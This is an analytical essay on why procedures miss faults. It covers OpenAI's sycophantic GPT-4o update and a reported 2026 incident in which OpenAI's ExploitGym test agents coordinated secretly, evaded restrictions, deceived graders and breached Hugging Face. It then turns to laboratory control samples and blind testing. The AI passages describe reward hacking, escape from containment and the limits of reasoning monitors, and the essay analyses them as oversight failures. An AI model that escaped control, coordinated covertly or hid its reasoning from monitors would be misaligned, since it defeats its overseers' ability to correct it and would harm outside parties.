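| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
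| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI adds red-teaming for its most capable models and for risky new features. It also tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

No test in the release procedure tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI knew about the risk. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned any of that into a check that a new model had to pass. This gap differs from the trams missing from an American list of vehicles, because the people who wrote that list had probably never thought about trams.

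The people who had doubts were what OpenAI called "experienced model designers", who knew the Model Spec thoroughly. They spent a long time with each new model to catch what the automated tests and user ratings might miss. Unlike most crowdworkers, they had expertise, information and a good deal of discretion. However, they couldn't decide what would block a release, so they had only part of a procedure designer's role.

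The testers also noticed only part of the problem. Some worried about a change in the model's tone and style, but none of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI might have found it harder to overrule a tester who had written "it agrees with whatever I say." Still, they had reported a real problem, and OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because some expert testers felt uneasy about it. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI now calls this "the wrong call" and says it should have paid closer attention to the testers. A different rule for weighing the testers' concerns against the scores would have helped more than having more perceptive testers.

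### Why the good user scores proved so little

User ratings are a poor test for sycophancy, since people often like a model that agrees with them. They were even less suitable here because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings in the A/B test to judge the result. If training on ratings makes a model too agreeable, testing it on ratings is unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI believes that this training change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

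An example with invented numbers shows how little the scores should have counted. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 updates are seriously sycophantic, and some testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 20% of the rest. They would raise doubts about 60 sycophantic updates and 180 sound ones, so an update they doubted would have a 25% chance of being sycophantic. Suppose users then like 90% of those sycophantic updates and 80% of those sound ones. That leaves 54 sycophantic updates and 144 sound ones, so a good score would raise the chance slightly, to 27%, and give no reason to worry less.

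With the same numbers, though, about three quarters of the updates that worry testers are fine. A company that cancelled all of them would lose a lot of good work, and it is easy to side with the testers now that everyone knows how the release turned out. It would be very useful to know how often OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble. But OpenAI could also have delayed the release for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers, which would have been a much smaller loss than cancelling it.

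OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and its own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback when adjusting the model. That explains how the fault arose, but a better release decision could have kept the faulty update from reaching users, whatever the cause.

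OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It would give hands-on testing more weight and send some updates first to volunteers for direct feedback. It would also announce small updates and list their known limitations.

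The sycophancy test adds a check for one fault to the procedure. The promise to act on testers' impressions could do more, because it applies to faults that nobody has named yet, but it is much vaguer. OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, to stop a release, so the same managers could weigh the same evidence under the new policy and release the update again.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI did hold back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. OpenAI was already under investigation for the second incident, so its 2025 promise may have had little to do with the decision.

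### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. On August 26 it published a technical report on the incident and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this sequence, seen from the staff's side:

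| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not explained |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped |
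| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity put an internal service out of action, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, repaired known weaknesses and told the software's maker |
| July 7 | | Restarted the hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in | |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data were affected |
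| July 19 | The security tool raised another alert | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Credentials found by OpenAI matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and began wider containment |

OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. Hugging Face had noticed the attack first and had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

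OpenAI's staff first saw some of this behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in, and saw it again two weeks before. OpenAI says in its technical report that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the July outage. But the responders who traced the alert on June 27 had known about the message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response evidently did not know what their own responders had found, or what another team had seen in May.

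The leaders didn't have that information, so the incident looked to them like an ordinary security problem. Their staff closed the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt the damaged service, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. Nobody seems to have asked why agents that were meant to work separately had been talking to one another. By July 8, a day after the tests resumed, the agents had set up another board.

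The delay mattered for training as well as for the extra time it gave the agents. The research model that did most of the damage had been trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found in a review that models had sometimes earned rewards during training after exploiting their surroundings, which encouraged them to do it again. Stopping one test on June 27 might therefore have prevented the July attack without removing the learned behaviour behind it. A proper response in May, when the internal team first saw the forbidden behaviour, could have led OpenAI to examine the training as well.

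Journalists quickly identified the observations in late May as missed chances (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*; Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). OpenAI largely accepts the criticism. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

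### What remains unknown about the June decision

The advice to let the test run on June 27 may have looked reasonable at the time, though it sounds reckless now. ExploitGym tests whether agents can break into software, so a security alert during a run could easily have looked like an expected result of the test, especially to someone on call who had no reason to think that agents were helping one another. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI employees.

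The independent investigation doesn't fill the gap either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to analyse the agents' behaviour only between July 7 and July 13. By July 7 staff had already seen the messages, let the June test continue and restarted testing after the outage. The investigators studied about 1,300 agent transcripts in detail, but their assignment didn't cover the most important human decisions.

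This makes it hard to know what kind of failure occurred on June 27. If OpenAI's written instructions required on-call staff to stop a test only when an outsider had got in, the staff followed the procedure correctly and its designers had left something out. If the staff were free to decide, they misjudged the evidence despite their expertise. They may also have been able only to advise, while someone else made the decision. Each case would need a quite different remedy.

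Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that calling the agents "rogue" distracts from how the company designed the tests and what its managers decided. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Investigators who can demand internal documents may learn what the staff were thinking if they ask about the staff as well as the models.

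### Employees who warned executives

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. The New York Times saw the emails, and Business Standard carries its story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). A spokesperson responded that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for reporting them, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews.

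These emails describe a different breakdown from the one in May and June. Leaders handling the July outage hadn't grasped what other staff had seen, whereas the executives who received the emails were warned and put the release schedule first. Better reporting channels could help with the first problem but not the second. Junior auditors are often reluctant to speak up, but these two employees did, to people with the authority to act.

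The employees' warning was also sound. OpenAI later confirmed that the software it used to monitor many other training runs did not run on the tests that led to the break-in. The employees had not predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but they didn't need to predict one to notice this gap in the procedure.

The complaints may be part of a longer pattern. According to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Those concerns were largely about outsiders, including foreign governments, obtaining sensitive information. They don't show that anyone ignored a warning about agents, but they make it less likely that the handling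 of the two emails was an exception.

Axios notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Their staff's responses to any early signs of a problem would make a useful comparison.

### Whether the behaviour fitted any category

In explaining its response, OpenAI says that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly" into traditional categories of safety or security incident. Recognising such behaviour may take specialists from several teams. This is plausible, because a security responder who sees suspicious activity will first want to know whether an intruder has got in. On June 27 none had, since the activity came from the company's own test. A researcher who studies why models misbehave would probably have been more interested in the message board, but might never have seen the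 alert.

This explanation covers only some of what happened. OpenAI had forbidden these agents to use the internet, so when a team saw agents using it in May, nobody needed a new category to recognise a breach. In July, responders also had a category for what they found, since they opened a security incident. Most of the individual observations were recognisable, but the company lacked a person or team who would see all of them together and had the power to keep the tests stopped until someone could explain them.

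OpenAI is adding a misalignment procedure to its plan for responding to safety incidents. The procedure will set severity levels and specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who may pause an activity, and who may approve restarting it. The behaviours listed so far include three that were part of the July attack: attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls.

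### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI's monitoring software now pages researchers and security staff when it detects dangerous behaviour. Under the most concrete new rule, they have 30 minutes to establish that an alert in the highest severity category is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

This reverses the default. On June 27 the test continued because nobody had found a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a sufficient reason to let it continue. Let *q* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the expected loss from letting a real problem run, and *C* the cost of a pause. Pausing is worthwhile when

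q × L > C

If ignoring a real alert would do 200 times as much harm as pausing, staff should pause even when there is only a 1% chance that the alert is real, because the expected harm from continuing is still twice the harm from pausing (0.01 × 200 = 2). Someone asked only whether there is a serious problem would probably say no at 1% and let the test run. The default matters most when an alert is probably false but ignoring a real one would do great harm.

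On July 19, the rule might have saved about four and a half hours. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents gained far-reaching control of some of OpenAI's own systems and, at 14:43, read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting something. Even if notification and the decision had each taken the full half hour, the pause would have come at about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that someone had rated the alert as severe and that the pause had worked.

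It is less certain that the rule would have changed the decision on June 27. The alert that day was accurate, and responders correctly identified its source. But "false positive" can mean either that the activity never took place or that it took place and was harmless. An on-call engineer who believed that hacking tests naturally produce such alerts could have declared this one a false positive in the second sense well within 30 minutes and let the test continue. The rule would be stronger if staff could dismiss an alert only by showing that the agents had stayed within their permissions.

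Whether staff investigate alerts also depends on how many are false. Suppose monitoring software reads 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 1,000. Staff would receive 100 false alarms a day, or about one every 14 minutes, and would surely start dismissing them after a glance. If the rate were one in 100,000, they would receive one a day and could investigate it properly. A pause-by-default rule therefore depends on the accuracy of the alerts that trigger it, and a company that wants to keep such a rule has to publish, or at least track, how many alerts turn out to be false.

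Finally, someone has to be able to carry out the pause. On September 20, less than four weeks after OpenAI published the rule, one of its research models escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed and that OpenAI paused training. The new list of behaviours covers such an escape, so the list wasn't the weak point. OpenAI had said in August that it was still working on tools to shut down tests across the company and to end them automatically if nobody responded to an alert.

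### A monitor tested on the incident that shaped it

OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, which uses software to read the reasoning that models write out as they work. It says the current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the system will catch the next incident. OpenAI had studied the attack and improved the software's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that occurred in it, then tested the software on the same attack. Seeded test items have the same problem, because the people preparing the test already know what the monitor has to find.

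The claim also combines two improvements, wider coverage and tuning. Before the incident, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It now requires the monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools. The wider coverage could help with many kinds of failure, and the case for it doesn't depend on hindsight, whereas the tuning may help mainly with attacks that resemble the last one.

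OpenAI could find out how much wider coverage and the improved software each contribute. It could run the June version of the software on the July transcripts to see what wider coverage alone would have achieved. It could also run the improved version on incidents that were not used to design it, to see whether it can detect anything unfamiliar. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour that OpenAI disclosed on September 16, and some of them might be suitable for this second test. The results would be more informative if they included the number of false alarms on ordinary runs.

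Even if the claim is completely accurate, a page on July 9 or 10 would have come about six weeks after the internal team saw the behaviour and nearly two weeks after responders traced the June alert. People had noticed the warning signs before the software would have detected the attack. The software's advantage is that it directly pages staff who can end the test. But those staff might also have let the test continue if they had reasoned as the on-call responders apparently did in June.

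The agents in July mostly wrote down what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the software that graded them, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Monitoring written reasoning will be much harder if a future model leaves its intentions out of that reasoning.

### New categories and the next unforeseen failure

Categories written after an incident are bound to resemble it. That is useful up to a point, because similar attacks are likely and responders should not have to work out from scratch that secret coordination between agents is serious. The category "attempts to get round boundaries" is also broad enough to include methods that nobody has seen yet. In the earlier formula, the new list raises *c*, the share of failures that the procedure covers.

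But the two incidents show that a remedy for one failure can easily miss the next. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let experts' doubts block a release. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so that rule did not apply to it. The 2026 list would not have helped with GPT-4o in 2025 either, because a chatbot that flatters its users does not break through boundaries or coordinate with other agents. OpenAI acknowledges that "Future incidents may not resemble this one".

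Some of OpenAI's other changes depend less on predicting the fault. Deciding in advance who can stop a test, and who must agree before it restarts, is useful whatever has gone wrong. The escalation procedure will handle employees' observations as well as automated alerts, and Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company is introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally. With such a process, the team that saw the messages in May would at least have had a way to report them. The process won't help much if executives respond to reports as they did to the two emails.

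Another possibility is to reconsider a task after any unexpected change. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argued soon after the attack that OpenAI had relied on a judgment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports Alabi's proposal that whenever an agent gains a new ability during a long task, someone should reassess what it can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should go on. Under that rule, the responders on June 27 would not have had to decide whether a message board counted as a safety incident or a security incident. The agents had gained the ability to communicate since the test was approved, and that alone would have required a reassessment.

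Someone would still have to define what counts as a change, since agents do new things constantly and reviewing each one would stop testing. A workable rule might require a review only when an agent does something that the test's designers had ruled out, or when an experienced observer can't explain what it is doing. The second condition would also have covered the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. It would produce false alarms, as in the invented example where three quarters of the testers' doubts were unfounded, so the review would have to be quick and take little effort. It would also have to be run by someone who isn't responsible for the release date.

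## Laboratory quality control, with announced and unannounced tests

OpenAI's new rule for pausing work will be hard to keep if too many of its alarms are false. Medical laboratories have used a similar rule for decades, and they can calculate in advance how often it will give a false alarm and how often it will miss a fault of a given size.

A hospital laboratory follows standard operating procedures, which are written instructions for preparing each specimen, running the instrument and reporting the result. The director or a quality manager usually decides how to check that a test is working, and technicians carry out the checks. Although the technicians follow procedures, they are trained specialists. The procedure also requires them to hold back results when a check fails, whereas few of the annotators described earlier could stop anything.

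### Control samples and their limits

A control sample contains a known amount of the substance the laboratory is measuring. Technicians measure it alongside the patients' specimens. It works much like a gold question, except that the technicians know which tube it is.

Repeated measurements of the same material vary, so the laboratory first measures the control many times and calculates the mean and the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely the readings scatter. Suppose the mean for a glucose control is 100 mg/dL and the SD is 2 mg/dL. A common rule is to reject a run of tests if the control result is more than 3 SD from the mean, here below 94 or above 106 mg/dL.

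After a breach, technicians hold back the patients' results and look for a cause, such as a spoiled reagent or a badly calibrated instrument. They correct it, measure the control again and retest the specimens. Measuring the control again without looking for a cause makes a fault easier to miss. If the instrument is reading 3 SD too high, the control has a 50% chance of passing each time, so accepting a pass on the second try would cut the chance of catching the fault from 50% to 25%.

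The chance of a breach follows from the normal distribution, the usual bell curve. If every reading is too high by Δ standard deviations, then

P(reject) = Φ(Δ − 3) + Φ(−Δ − 3)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and SD 1 falls below x. The table compares this rule with two others. The last column is for a laboratory that measures two controls in each run and rejects the run if either is more than 3 SD out, or if both are more than 2 SD out on the same side.

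| Shift in the readings | One control, 3 SD limit | One control, 2 SD limit | Two controls, combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 0.3% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1 SD | 2% | 16% | 6% |
| 2 SD | 16% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 SD | 50% | 84% | 87% |

Westgard's *Power Function Graphs for QC Rules*, from a publisher of training material for laboratories, gives the same false-alarm rates for a single control, 5% with the 2 SD limit and almost zero with the 3 SD limit. The combined rule detects large shifts nearly as well as the 2 SD limit, with far fewer false alarms, but the laboratory has to pay for a second control.

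With a 3 SD limit, a single run has about a 2% chance of catching a shift of 1 SD, but most shifts last until somebody corrects them, so each new run is another chance to catch them. With one run a day, a laboratory would take 44 days on average to catch a shift of 1 SD, six days for 2 SD and two days for 3 SD. A sound instrument would set off a false alarm about once a year, or about every three weeks with a 2 SD limit. Glucose readings that are 2 mg/dL too high for six weeks will hardly hurt anyone, so the 3 SD limit may be adequate for glucose but too loose for another test.

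The people who set the limits can get them wrong. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, cite a study of why laboratories did badly on tests sent by outsiders. More than half of those laboratories had set wider limits for their own controls than the instrument's manufacturer recommended. If a limit is 50% too wide, a technician who follows the procedure perfectly has a 7% chance of catching a 3 SD shift in one run, instead of 50%.

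### Faults that leave the control unchanged

All these figures assume that the fault affects the control. If a nurse or technician swaps two patients' specimens, the instrument will measure both accurately and the laboratory will send each result to the wrong patient. The chance of an alarm is the same 0.3% as on a day when nothing is wrong, and more controls would add only false alarms.

A change of reagent can also cause errors that the control doesn't reveal. Manufacturers process control material to preserve it, for instance by freeze-drying, so it may react differently from fresh blood. If a new batch of reagent leaves the control at 100 but makes every patient's reading 10% too high, the control will still pass every day.

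Laboratories know about both faults and can write steps to catch them. They can compare a patient's result with earlier ones, which may reveal a swap, and measure some patients' specimens with both the old and new reagents before changing over. In the earlier formula, those steps raise *c*, the share of failures that the procedure covers. The calculations in the table concern only *p_in*, the chance of catching a fault that the procedure covers. A laboratory can know *p_in* to within a fraction of a percent without knowing which faults its controls leave out.

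### Tests sent by outsiders

In proficiency testing, an independent organisation sends samples to many laboratories and scores their answers. American rules require at least three rounds a year for most regulated tests, with five samples in each, according to a review by Peterson and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A laboratory normally has to get four of the five right. If it fails, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Mycology* (2011) and related rules require it to train its staff, correct the problem and keep a record of these steps for two years.

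These tests find real faults. In one study that Peterson and colleagues describe, laboratory directors investigated repeated failures, and half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem, such as one with instruments or methods. The directors blamed the test's format or materials for only 4.4%. Laboratories' results also improve over time, partly because laboratories that keep failing may stop offering the test in question. But Peterson and colleagues found no study that clearly showed the tests reduced errors on patients' specimens.

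Part of the difficulty is that the organisers often compare a laboratory's results with those of others that use the same instrument and method, not with the true value. If every instrument of one model reads cholesterol 10% too high, all the laboratories using it will agree and pass. The same thing happened with the annotators who all labelled trams as buses.

Proficiency tests also cover only part of the work. A typical test starts when the sample reaches the laboratory and ends when the laboratory reports a number to the organiser, so it doesn't show whether a doctor ordered the right test or a nurse labelled the right tube. Somebody also has to decide which substances to test for. The government drew up its list in 1992, and in 2008 the list still included a test that had largely fallen out of use but not troponins, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. The College of American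 Pathologists, a professional body that accredits laboratories, had filled much of the gap by monitoring 423 substances, of which only 97 were on the government's list.

### What happens when laboratories don't know they are being tested

Most proficiency tests are announced. Before the United States tightened its law in 1988, some laboratories gave the test samples to their best analyst, measured them several times and reported the average, or compared results with another laboratory before submitting them. The law now requires staff to treat test samples like patients' specimens. But staff can usually tell the difference, because test samples may come in unusual containers, need mixing from powder or be flagged in the computer system.

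Researchers can measure how much announcing a test affects results by sending laboratories the same material twice, once openly and once in disguise. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, did this with up to 42 certified laboratories. They disguised blood from as many as 72 prepared batches as routine patients' specimens and submitted it for lead analysis. The same laboratories also received blood from those batches in an announced test. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater.

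The laboratories got 4.5% of the announced samples wrong and 17.7% of the disguised ones. If each round had five samples and a laboratory needed four correct to pass, it would fail about 2% of rounds at the announced error rate and about 22% at the disguised rate.

Laboratories varied widely around those averages. In the first phase, 13 of 22 performed significantly differently on the announced and disguised samples. Seven of the 22 passed the official, announced test but scored below 80% overall on the disguised samples. The researchers thought the discrepancies at two of those seven were large enough to need further investigation.

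Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories make a special effort on announced samples, but that most of the resulting differences are too small to matter clinically. This is reassuring about the typical laboratory, but much less so about the seven. The design also can't show what the special effort was. Staff may have repeated measurements, chosen a better analyst or checked their typing. Disguised samples also reached the laboratory by a different route, which may have caused some errors. Still, each laboratory had the same equipment for both kinds of sample and an official duty to treat them alike, so differences in resources between laboratories can't explain the gap.

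A pilot study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found something similar with lead in dust and paint. EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes how 12 clients of accredited laboratories hid test samples among their ordinary samples in three rounds. The test samples came from batches that the laboratories had already analysed in an announced test, generally less than 30 days before the first disguised round. All the laboratories had passed the announced test, but 29 of their results on the disguised samples, about 11%, fell outside that test's limits.

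Twelve laboratories each tested three announced samples, 36 in all. If their error rate had been 11% throughout, the chance of 36 acceptable results would have been about 1.5%. This figure is rough because a few laboratories produced most of the errors, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The evidence from mycology, the study of fungi, is harder to interpret. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) compared laboratories' error rates in announced tests with those in routine work. The test results came from 188 laboratories in New York State's programme between 1982 and 1994, and the routine results were identifications of the same species that 88 of those laboratories had made from patients' specimens. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, a common yeast, but significantly higher in routine work for *Candida tropicalis*, *Candida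 glabrata* and other common disease-causing fungi.

The laboratories may have been less careful when they didn't know anyone would check, but the fungi were also harder to identify. The announced programme sent ideal specimens grown in the best conditions, whereas those from patients may be poor. Reilly accepts that this may explain part of the difference. The blood-lead study is better evidence of how knowing about a test affects laboratories, since both sets of samples came from the same batches. The mycology study is more useful as a warning to people who write test items, including gold questions, because textbook cases can make a laboratory look better than it is even if nobody tries harder.

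### The case for blind tests in forensic laboratories

A test is blind if the people doing the work don't know it is a test. Gold questions are usually blind, but forensic laboratories, which analyse evidence for criminal cases, mostly rely on announced tests. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) reports that 98% of forensic laboratories in the United States did some proficiency testing in 2014, but only 10% did any of it blind, down from over 20% in 2002. Federal laboratories used blind tests much more than state and local ones.

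Announced tests can be unrealistic as well as easy to recognise. Mejia and colleagues cite research showing that the fingerprints in one supplier's tests were clearer than those in real cases. A fingerprint test may also consist of only a few prints to compare, which leaves out the rest of the work between the arrival of the evidence and the final report. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) likens proficiency testing to checking an instrument's calibration, where failing is a serious warning but passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field.

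Two studies of drug-testing laboratories in the 1970s, one of 24 laboratories and the other of 10, support the case for blind tests. In both, analysts missed more drugs when they didn't know they were being tested. They also reported more drugs that weren't there in the first study, but fewer in the second. The second result may be because analysts who recognise a test expect to find something, much as Anthropic's auditing teams knew that their model was hiding an objective.

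Blind tests can also reveal misconduct, which few other checks can. Mejia and colleagues distinguish innocent slips, poor work caused by inadequate training, and deliberate departures from the method. A colleague reviewing the paperwork can often find the slips and the poor work. Someone who invents results will try to make the paperwork look right, and will presumably do the work properly on an announced test.

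Suppose an analyst skips the analysis in one case out of ten and writes "drug present". A blind sample that contains the drug will never expose this, because the invented answer is correct. Each sample without the drug has a 10% chance of exposing it, and after 22 of them the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 90%. The test's designer has to include enough negative samples, but not so many that the analyst becomes suspicious. A wrong answer could still be an honest mistake, so somebody would have to check whether the instrument had been running.

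### Why blind tests are difficult to arrange

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory extended it to six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. The laboratory aims for blind tests to equal 5% of the casework in each discipline. Its quality staff prepare mock evidence, and the police help submit it as if it came from a real case.

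Examiners were good at spotting the fakes. They recognised some early tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat. They also know which drugs tend to come from which neighbourhoods and which officers make only large seizures. One examiner, looking for fingerprints on a crowbar, realised that nobody would hold one the way the prints suggested.

That was a nuisance for the quality staff, but it is encouraging for anyone who worries about failures outside the procedure. No step told the examiner to consider how a person holds a crowbar, yet the examiner noticed something odd that the people who prepared the test had overlooked, and told them. This one anecdote doesn't show how often examiners notice odd things in real evidence, but experts can evidently notice things they weren't told to look for, unlike the fingerprint analysts who overlooked a gorilla in an earlier experiment.

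The Houston laboratory has since reported 901 completed blind cases, all satisfactory, of which analysts recognised 51 as tests. If the other 850 contained no errors, the true error rate on cases like them is probably below 0.4%. This is far better than the blood-lead result, though the laboratory judged its own work and the total combines very different kinds of analysis. Examiners who know that any case might be a test may also take more care over every case. That would make the results a poor guide to laboratories without blind testing, but it would also give those laboratories a good reason to introduce it.

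Few laboratories could copy Houston quickly. Its director estimated that the blind programme costs as much as the announced one, and most laboratories would need to run both. The police have to cooperate, and an officer who is friendly with an examiner may give the test away. The laboratory's computer system has to mark test cases in a way that only quality staff can see. Somebody must also keep invented fingerprints and DNA profiles out of national databases. EPA also had trouble in its pilot, because many of the clients it approached were small organisations that sent in few samples, and it had to pay for the analyses to get them to take part.

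Fear of the results may be a bigger obstacle to blind testing than money. Forensic examiners in many disciplines have historically claimed an error rate of zero, and a court may order a laboratory to hand over its test results. Participants at a 2018 meeting of laboratory managers and academics agreed that a quality manager can't introduce blind testing without strong support from senior management. They thought this support was easier to win when a scientist was in charge than when the laboratory reported to the police. Mejia and colleagues would like laboratories to treat a failed test as a chance to learn, as airlines treat a crash in a flight simulator.

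The examiners may be less of a problem. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* describes a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, who had no particularly strong views about blind testing. Those whose laboratories already used it viewed it more favourably. Experience with it may have improved their opinion, or laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to adopt it.

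### Failures that a blind test can't reveal

A blind test shows how people work when they think nobody is checking. The failures it can catch are still largely those its designer imagined, but it can catch some others because the designer doesn't need to predict how the laboratory will go wrong. If a clerk swaps the test sample with another, the result will probably be wrong and the quality staff will investigate, even if they had never thought about swaps. In EPA's pilot, some of the most extreme results were invalid amounts that laboratories had reported to their clients, though a control sample might well have passed on the same day.

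Blind tests can reveal a fault only if it affects one of the test cases. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 at random has about a 59% chance of appearing at least once in 900 blind tests. A laboratory that runs 50 tests a year would probably wait more than a decade to see it.

More tests won't prepare a laboratory for a kind of case that nobody thinks to include in them. Suppose a forensic laboratory tests its analysts with cocaine, heroin and harmless powders, and then a new drug that the laboratory's standard method can't detect reaches the city. The analysts could pass every blind test and still report the new drug as harmless. One of them might notice something odd about the powder, as the examiner did with the crowbar, but the laboratory couldn't tell from its test scores how likely that was.

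## Contaminated heparin and the Immensa laboratory: failures noticed outside the laboratory

Something very like the invented example of the undetectable drug happened with a real medicine. In 2007 and 2008, heparin, a common blood thinner, reached American hospitals mixed with a substance that the official tests didn't detect. Hospital staff found out because patients reacted to it. In 2021, a laboratory in Wolverhampton, England, told tens of thousands of people with COVID-19 that they didn't have it, and people outside the laboratory were again the first to notice.

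### What the official heparin tests measured

Manufacturers extract heparin from pigs' intestines, and hospitals use it to stop blood clotting, for instance in dialysis machines, which filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. The US Pharmacopeia, a private organisation that sets quality standards for American medicines, wrote the tests for heparin's potency and purity, and manufacturers' quality-control staff carried them out. The staff measured potency by adding the drug to sheep's plasma and seeing how much it delayed clotting. They checked purity by looking for particular impurities, such as protein, heavy metals and bacterial toxins.

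The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a popular food supplement made from animal cartilage. Like heparin, it consists of sugar chains carrying sulfate groups, but it has fewer of these groups and does little to prevent clotting. Adding more sulfate groups makes it better at preventing clotting. In a call with reporters covered by BioPharm International, Janet Woodcock, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said that the altered substance doesn't occur in nature and that it "mimics heparin's activities", so it looks like heparin in standard tests.

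An example with invented numbers shows how a contaminated batch could pass the potency test. Suppose pure heparin has 180 units of activity per milligram, the contaminant has 40, and a batch needs at least 140 to pass. A batch that is one quarter contaminant has 0.75 × 180 + 0.25 × 40 = 145 units and passes. If the contaminant were replaced with an inert powder, the batch would have 135 units and fail. The test measured how strongly a batch delayed clotting, but didn't identify the substances responsible. The purity tests also missed the contaminant because it wasn't one of the impurities they covered.

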